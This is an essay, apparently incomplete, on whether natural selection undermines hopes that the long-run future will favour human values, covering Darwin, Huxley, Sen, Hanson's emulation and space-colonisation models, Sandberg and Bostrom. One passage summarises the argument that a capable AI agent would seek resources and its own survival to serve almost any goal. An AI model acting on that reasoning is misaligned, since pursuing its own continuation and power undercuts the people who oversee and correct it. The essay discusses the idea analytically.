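# Does natural selection undermine the expectation that long-run progress will favour human values?

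## What selection is, and why it was once taken for progress

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when its members differ in traits they pass on and some survive longer or multiply faster than others. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain where species come from. The definition isn't limited to plants and animals, and people have since applied it to languages, firms, states and computer programs.

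The Darwinian objection to optimism about the long-run future is one of these applications. Many people expect the distant future to go well because human life has improved so far, an expectation close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the Panglossian view. The objection is that over long periods the world fills with whatever is best at copying itself, expanding or gaining power, and nothing guarantees that whatever prevails will share human values. The argument has four steps.

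1. Things that differ from one another (organisms, customs, companies, programs) compete for limited room and resources.
2. The variants that spread better come to make up most of the population.
3. Spreading well and being good by human standards are different properties.
4. So a good outcome needs some reason beyond the passage of time.

The second step is close to arithmetic, at least where the variants keep their character as they spread. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Two different properties can still be correlated, as height and weight are, and an optimist may think that kindness or honesty usually helps a society to spread. That is a good reply because it names a cause, as the fourth step requires.

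The argument therefore challenges the assumption that the progress of the last few centuries will simply continue, but it does not by itself predict disaster. Someone can accept all four steps and still expect a splendid future if they have a further reason, such as thinking that decent societies outcompete cruel ones or that people will take control of what spreads.

### The conditions for selection

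In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin published the three conditions usually given for natural selection, which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich restate in *The Selfish Machine?* Individuals in a population must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring must be correlated in what each contributes to later generations (heredity). Lewontin's first version referred to bodies and behaviour. By 1985 he had removed those references, leaving three abstract principles that are each necessary and together sufficient for selection.

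Fitness here means the rate at which a variant survives and multiplies in a given environment. It implies nothing about worth.

Selection can act on the bread recipes in a town. Bakers use different recipes, customers prefer some of the loaves, and apprentices learn the recipe of whichever bakery has work for them. After some decades, a few recipes account for most of the bread. If every baker had used the same recipe, customers would have had nothing to choose between. If customers had bought at random, the mix of recipes would have changed without direction. And if every apprentice had invented a recipe from scratch, the success of the old ones would not have affected what was baked later. Philosophers call selection "substrate-neutral" because it can happen, as it does here, without DNA.

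These conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them to different degrees. Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed arranging evolving populations along several dimensions: how faithful the copying is, how much success depends on a thing's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness. Animals that breed sexually score high on most of these. Empires and human societies are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction. Companies are a difficult case because they borrow ideas from competitors, so a practice can spread even if the firm that invented it doesn't, and lines of descent merge.

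This matters for the objection because much of what it concerns lies in the marginal region. Its subjects are states, economies and perhaps whole civilisations, for which biology offers a looser guide than it does for finches. (How fully AI systems meet the conditions has been in dispute since 2023.)

Replicators and power-seekers are also easily confused, but they are different sorts of winner. A replicator is anything that is copied with its traits largely intact, such as a gene, a practice or a program. A power-seeker is an agent or organisation that acts to gain resources or influence, whether or not it copies itself. A chain letter, for example, is a replicator with no aims. A dictator who has no children and trains no successor seeks power without replicating.

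Several writers on AI, among them Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argue that a capable agent would seek resources and its own survival even if it had no evolutionary history, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. Boudry and Friederich rightly treat this argument as separate from selection. It concerns what one agent would do on reflection, whereas selection requires a population and concerns which of its agents are left after a long time. The two can combine. If many agents hold resources and some try harder than others to get more, those that try harder may end up with most of the total, even if none of them ever has offspring.

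### The arithmetic of small differences

The standard mathematical form of the second step is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population, or of its resources, that belongs to type i, and the shares of all types add up to 1. The derivative dx_i/dt is how fast that share changes over time, t. The fitness of type i, f_i, is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share.

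The equation follows from ordinary compound growth. If each type's holdings grow at its own rate f_i, the total grows at the average rate f̄, and a type's share of the total grows at the difference, f_i − f̄. Types that grow faster than average gain share, and slower types lose it. Because the equation multiplies this difference by the type's current share, x_i, a rare type gains little at first in absolute terms, however fast it grows.

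With only two types, the ratio of one share to the other changes by a constant percentage each year, equal to the gap between their growth rates.

Suppose a type holds 99% of all resources and grows 0.1% a year more slowly than its only rival, perhaps because its members spend a little on things that don't add to growth. The ratio of its resources to its rival's starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by 0.1% a year.

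| Years elapsed | Share of the slower type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 2,000 | 93.1% |
| 4,600 | about 50% |
| 6,000 | 19.7% |
| 8,000 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% |

The share falls below half after about 4,600 years. The slow early change seems the most useful part of the table. Someone with two centuries of excellent records would see the share fall from 99% to 98.8% and might reasonably attribute the drop to measurement error.

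The time a type takes to lose its majority is the natural logarithm of the starting ratio divided by the growth gap, so the gap matters much more than the head start. At a gap of 0.1% a year, a type that begins with 99.99% keeps its majority for about 9,200 years, only twice as long as one that begins with 99%, although its rival starts a hundred times smaller. At a gap of 1% a year, the type that begins with 99% loses its majority in 460 years.

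The example leans on three assumptions, none of them innocent.

The calculation assumes constant growth rates. Real growth rates depend on the surroundings and on which other types are present, and a type that does well while rare may do badly once common. If the faster-growing type changes every few centuries, the two may trade places indefinitely. Also, nothing on a finite planet can grow at even 1% a year for ten thousand years, since its holdings would multiply by a number with 44 digits. This second problem is less serious, because the result depends only on the difference between the two rates, and a difference can persist while both types stagnate or shrink.

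It also leaves out coordination. The slower type holds a majority for more than four thousand years. In that time its members could tax the faster type, outlaw its methods or copy them, if they noticed what was happening and could agree on a response.

It also assumes that inheritance is faithful, so that everything the faster type gains stays with that type for good. The outcome is very sensitive to this assumption. If one ten-thousandth of the faster type's holdings passes each year to people who live in the slower way, such as heirs who prefer to paint, the slower type's share settles at 10%. If the yearly transfer reaches one thousandth, which equals the growth gap, the slower type never loses its lead.

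If the growth rates of the types stay fixed, the average fitness f̄ can never fall, which helps to explain why people took selection for progress. It rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population, a simple case of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. But suppose each type also has a fixed score for how good it is by human standards. The average score changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and fitness, which is the core of an equation that George Price published in 1970. Selection therefore makes the world better by human standards when better types spread faster and worse when they spread more slowly, while average fitness rises in both cases.

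### Evolution as progress, from Spencer to Sen

The belief that evolution means progress is older than the theory of natural selection. In his 1857 essay *Progress*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer complained that people judged changes by their effect on human happiness. He proposed to set human interests aside and define progress in itself, as a change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, or from uniform material to a structure of many different parts, as when a seed becomes a tree. He then traced this same law through the solar system, the Earth's crust, living things, government, commerce, language and art.

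Yet the essay ends by calling progress a "beneficent necessity", outside human control, though nothing in the definition supports the word "beneficent". Spencer had set happiness aside on the opening pages so that his law would cover planets as well as parliaments, and such a law gives no reason to expect good parliaments. The third step of the argument is meant to block this inference. The mistake did not hurt his reputation. *Herbert Spencer and 'Inevitable' Progress*, in History Today, puts the number of his books in print at over a million when he was most famous.

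Darwin was more careful about mechanism, but he too ended *On the Origin of Species* with the hope that bodily and mental endowments would "tend to progress towards perfection". In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he gave an argument for moral progress, which the philosopher Michael Ruse quotes in an essay for The New Atlantis. Darwin wrote that high morality gives a man little or no advantage over others of his own tribe, but that a tribe with many loyal, brave and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes. Because tribes have always supplanted one another, he reasoned, the standard of morality should tend to rise everywhere.

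This is a claim that goodness and fitness covary positively, and it gives a reason why. It is probably the optimists' best argument in the early literature. But it covers only the part of morality that helps a tribe win. Darwin's list includes obedience but not mercy to the defeated tribe. Darwin also saw how much the content of morality might depend on circumstances. He wrote that if humans had grown up under the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

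By then Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, had already applied Darwin's theory to machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name Cellarius in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, he suggested that usefulness to man plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. In his account, people choose which machines to improve and multiply, and so breed their own successors. He predicted that machines would in time keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, well fed and well treated, because the machines would need people to tend them and build new ones.

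It is hard to know how seriously to take Butler's letter, which also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. But the machines it describes as our successors are morally better than people, with no avarice, jealousy or guilty conscience. Boudry and Friederich observe that many early forecasts of machine evolution assumed that natural selection drives life towards perfection, and Butler's description fits that pattern. Yet he evidently took no comfort in the machines' superiority, because he calls for all of them to be destroyed immediately and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

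Thirty years later, T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, directly attacked the equation of evolution with progress in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He traced the mistake to the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" and so takes on a moral flavour, although what is fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest organisms might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red, and nobody would call that an advance.

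Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but he pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution could explain how people came to have both kinds of feeling, but it could not give a reason to prefer either. Philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore pressed similar objections. Huxley concluded that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the struggle for existence, "not on imitating the cosmic process, still less in running away from it". He argued that law and custom check the struggle at every step and aim to fit as many people as possible to survive.

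Huxley's lecture startled its audience. In *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, the philosopher Andrew Seth thought it seemed like a recantation, coming from a pioneer of evolution. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, Leslie Stephen repeated Huxley's image of the small human world pitted against the cosmos and feared that the human world "may get the worst of it".

Stephen's worry is fair, and behind it is the puzzle of how people can oppose the struggle for existence if they are products of it. Huxley conceded in a note that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the general process of evolution, just as the governor of a steam engine is part of the engine. A governor does hold down the speed, but only while the rest of the engine keeps it in place. Huxley did not show that competition between societies would spare those whose ethics best restrained the struggle among their members.

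Darwin had written of natural selection working for the good of each being. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins argued instead that selection builds whatever traits spread the genes behind them, because bodies are temporary and only genes last, as copies. He introduced the general term "replicator" and said that successful replicators last, produce many copies, and are copied accurately. He argued that tunes, ideas and fashions could be replicators too, and coined the word "meme" for them.

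On this view, something can spread without being good for anyone. A gene can spread if it helps an animal breed early in life and cripples it later, and so can a habit that harms everyone who picks it up, provided they pass it on first. Dawkins nevertheless reached a conclusion close to Huxley's, claiming that humans, alone on Earth, can rebel against their replicators.

The economist Amartya Sen re-examined the idea of progress in an essay for the London Review of Books in November 1992. He did not dispute Darwin's account of how evolution works, but he objected to judging progress by the excellence of the species produced and measuring that excellence by reproductive success. He suggested looking instead at the quality of the lives that creatures can lead.

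Sen argued that fitness is a poor measure of progress even on its own terms. One variant may beat another in one environment and lose to it in the next. Rankings can also be circular, as when one tennis player beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Species that flourished in different ages faced different surroundings, so a later species' success does not show that it was fitter in general. Some of evolution's apparent achievement was also luck. Without the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs, humans might not exist.

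Sen's deeper question was why anyone should care about fitness. Male primates that fight over females have larger canines than monogamous ones, but it does not follow that the monogamous ones are missing something. Sen then imagined tyrants who keep a population of vassals in inhuman conditions until the vassals evolve into useful slaves, dogged survivors and very rapid breeders. Measured by reproductive success, this is an improvement. He concluded that natural selection promotes what people have reason to value only to the extent that those things coincide or correlate with an advantage in propagation, which is the relationship Price's covariance describes.

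Sen thought people could use their values to judge selection even if selection had produced those values. Colour vision may have evolved for finding prey and avoiding predators, but people also use it to look at Cézanne. Pain is a useful signal, but no one concludes that it is good. Sen's view seems right, but it leaves open whether people can prevent the outcomes of selection that they condemn.

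Adrian Bowyer, an engineer, raised that point in a letter the magazine printed in January 1993. Sen had ended by saying that the world needs Darwin only in moderation, and Bowyer objected that people could not choose moderation. Selection requires only that information is copied, that errors sometimes occur in the copying, and that the information's effect on its carrier changes its chances of being copied again. Bowyer wrote that evolution had enabled people to analyse this process but could not enable them to escape it.

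Sen, however, wanted people to change their surroundings, not to escape selection. Fitness depends on surroundings, so a town that builds drains changes who survives there while selection continues. Bowyer's letter raises a stronger doubt about how long such arrangements last. The town's council, and the customs that lead people to elect such councils, are also variants, and they compete with those of other towns.

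## Robin Hanson's models of copied minds and the race into space, from 1994

How long a town can hold out against its neighbours depends partly on how fast selection works, and among people it works slowly. A generation takes decades, children reject their parents' values, and adults pick up habits from people they aren't related to. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, an artificial-intelligence researcher who later became an economist at George Mason University, described a technology that would remove most of these limits on the speed of selection. Four years later he modelled a wave of colonists spreading between the stars, too far apart for anyone to tax or punish. In both models, Hanson put the worry about selection in economic terms, with prices and growth rates that a critic can dispute.

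### From cheap copies to low wages

An emulation (Hanson's early word was "upload") is a hypothetical copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. To make one, engineers would record every small unit of a brain and its connections, then run a model of how each unit responds to its neighbours. They wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does. Hanson supposed that emulations would arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch.

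Hanson's example is a contract lawyer. Suppose, using invented prices, that she is an emulation who earns $10 an hour and runs on a computer that costs $1 an hour, including electricity and cooling. A copy of her would earn $9 an hour more than it costs. She needs no savings to make one, because a lender will advance the price of the hardware against the copy's earnings. The copy can start work at once, without a childhood or law school.

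But each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. If clients as a group spend a fixed sum on contracts, ten times as many lawyers will each earn a tenth as much. Copying is still profitable at $5 an hour, when a new copy earns $4 after costs, and at $2, when it earns $1. The incentive to copy disappears only as the wage nears $1. If factories could double the number of computers every month, the whole fall would take less than four months.

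Most lawyers may refuse to make copies that would live on so little, but their refusal doesn't keep the wage up. If 990 emulated lawyers insist on $6 an hour and ten accept $1.50, those ten can keep making copies until the wage falls to about $1.50. By then nearly all contract lawyers are copies of the ten, and the other 990 have lost their jobs, although the profession is larger than ever. Hanson noted that the ten would do better if they agreed to limit their numbers, so his argument needs enough willing copiers to make such a cartel unworkable.

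In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimated how far wages would fall. Once about 1,000 people have become emulations that compete for jobs, and engineers have about 1,000 useful ways to adjust a mind, he expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that means at most $4. Economists call this condition, in which population grows until average income is close to subsistence, Malthusian. Hanson points out that most people before the industrial era, and almost all animals, have lived this way, and he calls the present exception a "dreamtime".

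Flesh-and-blood lawyers couldn't live on the new wage either. Hanson expected them to live on capital instead. Total wealth would rise even as pay fell, so anyone with shares or land could stop working and still get richer. He suggested taxing emulations to support people who own nothing but their ability to work, though he conceded that political systems have often failed to find such bargains.

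The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), called Hanson's growth rate the book's craziest claim. Hanson projected that the economy would double every month, partly because 3D printers can already print about half of their own parts in three days. Caplan replied that zoning rules, scarce materials and any crucial task that emulations did badly would slow growth drastically. He may well be right about the timetable, but the wage argument doesn't depend on it. Wages fall if copies multiply faster than the work and equipment available to them, however long that takes.

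Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same argument to AI systems that can do human work, so the argument does not depend on brain scans. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a monumental project. A digital workforce would therefore grow quickly while the supply of everything else it needs stayed nearly fixed. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson found that machines at first raise wages by making people more productive in the jobs they keep, and that wages can fall only later, when machines take over most jobs. A long period of rising wages may therefore give little warning of a later fall.

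### Which minds get copied most

Low wages are only half of Hanson's 1994 argument. The other half concerns values, and it is closer to the Darwinian objection.

Hanson accepted that, given enough generations, inherited values should come to favour the largest population and fastest growth that technology allows. He thought this was too slow to matter yet among ordinary people, since a few centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations. Copying minds would speed up the process and make the inheritance of values more complete. In the calculation with two competing types, a small share of heirs switching to the slower-growing way of life each year was enough to protect it. A copied adult starts with all of the original's values, so almost no copies would switch.

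The minds that spread at first are those of able people who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard. Ability matters because a lawyer who charges $2.50 an hour costs clients less than one who charges $1.50 but works half as fast. Lenders would speed up the spread by looking for candidates with these traits, since they are the most likely to repay. That makes part of the process closer to domestication, in which breeders or designers plan ahead and select for traits they want.

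Over further rounds of copying, Hanson expected selection to favour whichever lineage earns the best long-term return and so can buy the most copies. Emulations reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, but so would those who copied themselves wildly because they enjoyed the company, since they would squander their capital. He thought leisure would survive as far as it pays for itself in better work, so emulations wouldn't become as poor as possible, but "frills" that don't pay for themselves would disappear.

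Hanson expected attitudes to death and to having children to change. An emulation might copy itself for a risky venture, knowing that the copy would lose its computer if the money ran out. Many people would call that death. Others would think it no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expected their attitude to prevail. Because a new child would cost far more than a copy of an adult, he also expected the desire for children to fade, though perhaps slowly.

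By 2016 Hanson had described this scenario in more detail. In it, most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Typical members are smart, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and work perhaps twelve hours a day. Copies that end after a single task do most of the work. Several of these traits are virtues by ordinary standards, so the covariance between goodness and fitness could be positive for honesty or diligence and negative for parenthood and idle pleasure.

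Caplan thought Hanson had not taken his argument far enough. He asked why employers who can choose a handful of people to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's forecasts rely heavily on analogies with ordinary people, and those analogies weaken as the selection gets stricter. Caplan found the prospect of such docile workers reassuring, since they would pose no threat to their owners.

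Caplan was less reassured by Hanson's own, livelier emulations. They run so fast that they experience millennia in one human year, and he calculated that a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each of their generations comes to about 40% per human year. This calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent, which is probably too pessimistic, since stable property law in one generation makes it more likely in the next. Still, Hanson's comparison of humans with comfortable retirees has to hold for what the emulations would experience as a very long time.

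### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks copied minds, or emulations, could find their lives worthwhile. They need not go hungry or fall ill, they can spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings, and low status hurts less where nearly everyone is poor. In his 1994 essay he compared highly copied minds to parents, who could have a richer life without children but choose to have them anyway. He also argues that productive people tend to be happier, so a utilitarian who counts the creatures that find life worthwhile should approve of such a future.

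Caplan complained that some of Hanson's reassurances have the opposite effect to the one intended. Hanson reminds readers that subsistence wages are historically normal, but a parent whose child will earn such a wage would not feel better on hearing that almost every animal has shared the same fate.

Hanson had argued that pain probably doesn't motivate workers well, because employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it. Caplan's more serious objection is that those workers can quit. Where workers could not quit, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, overseers used pain freely, and even the nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson's partial answer is that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. But if cruelty raised output even slightly, competition would favour the owners who used it, so his optimism depends on the unproven claim that pain doesn't make minds work better.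 Hanson had also warned in 1994 that thieves might steal one copy and torture millions of duplicates into working.

If the emulations said that their lives were good, that would be weak evidence, because lenders and employers would have copied the minds most inclined to say so. Amartya Sen's vassals, whom tyrants shaped into useful slaves, might also say that their lives were good. The comparison is not quite fair to Hanson, since Sen assumed inhuman conditions, while emulations might live in comfort and may really love their work even if selection is the reason they do.

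Part of the disagreement is over who counts as our descendants. In another post for Econlib, Caplan reported that he and Hanson agreed almost completely on the facts. Both expected biological humans to keep living well above subsistence, while a vastly larger number of machines would earn only enough to keep running. Hanson calls those machines our descendants, but Caplan reserves the word for biological humans, which makes the same forecast fairly optimistic by his definition.

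### Why more room does not keep incomes high

Settling space would relieve crowding only temporarily. Even if settlers spread from Earth at the speed of light, the volume they occupy would grow only as the cube of time. After t years it would be growing by 3/t a year, so its growth rate would fall from 3% in year 100 to 1% in year 300 and 0.03% in year 10,000. A population growing 1% a year would therefore be growing faster than its territory after three centuries. An economy that doubled every month would reach that point in less than five months, long before its ships could reach another star.

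Over 10,000 years, the gap becomes enormous. Growth of 1% a year would multiply a population by about e^100. A sphere 10,000 light-years in radius would contain about 17 billion stars if they were as closely spaced throughout as they are near the Sun. Even if the population had started with one person, each descendant would have about two grams of matter, including the matter in the stars.

This shows that new territory can't keep average income high for long unless something else restrains population growth. Wherever the tendency to multiply is heritable, selection works against whatever is restraining it. The argument doesn't show that people will multiply at 1% a year. Many populations today are barely growing, and physical limits would stop such growth long before it reached the two-gram point.

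### The race for unclaimed stars

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) for people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence. He began with some astronomers who had used selection to reach optimistic conclusions. Michael Papagiannis had argued in 1984 that only civilisations that outgrow material expansion survive, so that "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" would fill the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can colonise much. Like Darwin's argument about loyal tribes, these proposals hold that goodness and fitness go together. But they work only if selection eliminates every expansionist group, and Sagan and Newman themselves wrote that the adaptation must apply to every individual "with very high precision". Hanson's conclusion requires only a few fast-moving lineages.

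His model treats stars as oases in a desert. Colonists land at one, build up its economy, and send out "seeds", each able to found a colony elsewhere. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim in advance. The colonists must also differ in their preferences, pass them on, and be free to act on them for many generations.

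A colony chooses how long to stay before launching (s), how far its seeds fly (x) and at what speed (v), and how much to spend on making them robust. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that it founds on empty ground is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

where R(s) is what the colony has available after staying s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Faster and tougher seeds cost more, and longer flights kill more of them. The lineage advances at an average speed of x / (s + x/v), the distance of one hop divided by the time spent waiting and flying.

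At the front of the wave, selection favours the highest average speed that still keeps G at 1 or more. Hanson reasons that if frontier colonies usually founded more than one successor, some of their descendants could give up part of that surplus to leave a little earlier, pull ahead, and become the new front. This can continue until no surplus is left, so a frontier colony eventually founds an average of exactly one new colony, however many seeds it launches.

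Suppose seeds fly ten light-years at half the speed of light and one in a hundred survives. Patient colonies wait 200 years and launch 1,000 seeds, so ten succeed. Hasty colonies wait 100 years and launch 100 seeds, so one succeeds. The patient lineage multiplies tenfold each generation while the hasty one only replaces itself, but the hasty lineage crosses 1,000 light-years in 12,000 years and the patient one takes 22,000. Only hasty colonies are therefore at the front, and those of their descendants who later slow down are the first to be able to claim everything behind it.

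Any spending that doesn't help a colony launch has a similar effect. If a taste for music delays departure by one year per generation, the musical colonists are a century behind after a hundred generations. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Frontier colonists take what supports rapid growth and ignore the rest, so a region they have passed through might be quiet but contain vast unused resources.

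Hanson acknowledges that the paper leaves out cooperation and property rights among colonies, and that it barely covers slower waves of settlers who might follow with different values and use what the first wave left.

### Coordination, and what happens behind the frontier

A decade later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson retold the model for general readers and stated that selection determines what colonists are like only if they fail to coordinate. A strong government could in principle last a million years and ensure that every colonist shared one standard personality and suppressed deviation in neighbours and descendants. If that personality preferred slow expansion, the colonists would expand slowly.

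Hanson also described when such control would become impossible. While the economy near Earth is growing and innovating, anyone who sets off early risks being overtaken by richer and better-equipped pursuers. That risk falls as growth slows, and once technology stops improving, nobody can catch colonists who already travel at the maximum possible speed. After enough colonists with varied goals have escaped, nobody at home can use threats or rewards to influence the frontier. Coordination therefore has to happen early, probably before anyone has seen the frontier society it is meant to prevent.

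Hanson makes two concessions that affect how bad the outcome is. He thinks the colonists' lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals and subsistence farmers, but that the colonists could still find nobility and happiness in them. The other concession matters more for the long-run value of the settled universe, because most of its volume lies far behind the front.

 

A colony that leaves a few settlers behind when it launches loses very little speed, so selection against doing this is weak. Those settlers can then fill the region, and they can keep it if, as Hanson assumes, defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one. He calls their goals "somewhat arbitrary", since the race did not shape them. Most of the settled universe might therefore go to people whose values were not selected by competition at the front, at least until they begin competing locally.

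Hanson gave these assumptions together at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He treated the frontier as a baseline for comparing other scenarios, not as a forecast of the typical future.

### Few generations, and the cost of speed

Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, so they go through the many generations that selection requires. At ten light-years a hop, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method that takes about two. A civilisation would use a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe would then send others to the stars around it. Over two generations, a strategy with a 10% advantage per generation gains 21%, far too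 little to drive out its rivals.

Sandberg (2018) himself draws this contrast with Hanson in *Space races*. He also found that probes on very long trips get farther if they sometimes stop to refuel, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe. At half the speed of light, one stop every billion years extends a probe's reach by 86%. These stops add a few generations, far fewer than thousands.

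Which model applies depends largely on engineering. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. If he is wrong, selection would have little time to act during the expansion, and the values of whoever launches the first probes would matter much more. Even then, the inhabitants of each galaxy would have billions of years to compete after arriving.

The two also differ on how much a race would consume. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that can convert matter entirely into energy. If it builds probes from a fraction f of the mass set aside for a launch and burns the rest to accelerate them, their speed is c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. The table applies his formula to a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe and the fuel needed for braking.

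| Share of launch mass burnt | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Arrival behind a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866 | 155 million years |
| 90% | 0.995 | 5 million years |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 50,000 years |
| 99.9% | 0.9999995 | 500 years |

For a lone civilisation, the options in the lower rows are hardly worth the fuel. The argument for expecting enormous waste is that, in a race where the first to arrive keeps everything, a lead of five million years decides who owns a galaxy.

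Sandberg nevertheless concludes that the waste would be small, because the launch mass is tiny compared with what the probes can reach. By his figures, the mass of one solar system could send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the million billion stars in a supercluster, at 96% of light speed. Collisions with dust and gas also limit useful speed, and beyond that limit more fuel brings almost no benefit. A group that rushes can even lose the race. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years, while a group with fewer resources that first gathers more nearby arrives after 214. This resembles Carl Shulman's 2012 reply that patient colonists need not lose.

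The weak point in Sandberg's conclusion is that rivals can compete on more than speed. Once both have reached the speed limit, either can still send more probes in the hope that one gets through first, and he acknowledges that such "lottery tickets" could consume any amount of resources. In a standard economic model of contests, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90%. It is unsettled whether a race for galaxies would resemble that contest. If the rivals can see each other's resources, the weaker side may know that it will lose and decide not to race, or the two may agree to divide the galaxies and save the fuel.

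Sandberg thinks that bad rules at the start of settlement, or none, could still lead to major waste, because groups that spread far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements. He cites an estimate that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. He and Hanson largely agree that any rules for the race have to be in force before the ships are out of reach.

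## Nick Bostrom's case against trusting evolution, 2004

Hanson thought that poor emulations and hard-pressed colonists could still find their lives worthwhile. Nick Bostrom thought the winners of such contests might have no experiences at all. He circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) in May 2001 and thanked Hanson, among others, for comments on it. In the paper he describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while everything people care about disappears.

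Bostrom doesn't predict either future. He sets aside sudden disasters, and also futures in which life becomes simpler, because he wants to show that things could go wrong even while evolution keeps moving "upward". His target is the Panglossian view, that past progress is good grounds for expecting evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He thinks nobody has strong evidence about which traits future conditions will reward, so the reasonable attitude is agnosticism. (He also suspects that past progress owed much to luck, since only the lucky planets have anyone on them to look back, but he mostly puts that objection aside.)

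His argument has six premises.

1. People are capable of play, love and art because these capacities were adaptive in the past.
2. Future conditions may reward other traits, especially once engineers can copy minds and take them apart.
3. If they do, agents that spend resources on worthwhile activities will lose ground to agents that don't, unless someone intervenes.
4. That would be a disaster, even if the losers survived.
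5. The only lasting way to prevent it is to change which traits are fit.
6. Only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, can do that for long.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough for agnosticism. Premises 5 and 6 concern the remedy and matter only if the default course is bad. Bostrom (2002) had already outlined the reasoning in eleven steps in *Existential Risks*, where he called it "a suggestive narrative" and not a rigorous proof. The 2004 version is more careful, but parts of it are still a suggestive narrative.

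### Minds that outsource themselves

The first scenario begins with emulations that copy themselves, as in Hanson's models. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads.

An emulation now has to decide which of its abilities to keep. If it does arithmetic for only ten minutes a day, one shared arithmetic module could serve 144 such customers, so renting is cheaper than owning. It then rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and makes its personal decisions. Bostrom compares emulations that prefer to do all this themselves to people who knit their own cardigans as a hobby, except that this hobby loses the emulations business.

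Bostrom argues that evolution could eventually leave no conscious beings. A company contains people, but hardly anyone thinks that the company feels pleasure or pain, and people dissolve it without remorse when it stops being useful. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a small piece of brain that causes seizures does not harm that piece. If the most efficient units turn out to be single modules or vast colonies of them, an economy could be far richer and more intelligent than ours without anyone in it being conscious. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing people, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, but he fears that the machines that replace us would lack consciousness.

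The scenario depends on complete outsourcing, which may not happen. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms do some work themselves, rather than buy everything on the market, because using the market has its own costs. Modules might similarly work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, because each needs tailoring to the others. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it, since the design of human minds may be best only for human brains.

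A colony of modules might also be conscious. Bostrom gives no theory of consciousness that would settle whether it is, and people who think the right kind of information processing is enough for experience may expect conscious experience to be widespread in the outsourcers' economy. But that would only make an economy without consciousness less likely, and Bostrom only needs to show that nobody can rule it out.

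### Work without play

In the second scenario the workers are conscious but do nothing but work. Bostrom lists humour, games, dancing, friendship, parenting, food and drink among the things that give human life meaning. People evolved to want these things under conditions that rewarded such behaviour, but future conditions might instead reward non-stop drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He considers today's abundant leisure weak evidence against this, because people currently have fewer children than they could support.

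This is close to Hanson's world of emulations, where leisure survives only to the extent that it makes workers more productive. But if someone found a mind that did equally good work without leisure, Hanson's reasoning implies that copies of that mind would take over.

### Whether art would survive as a signal

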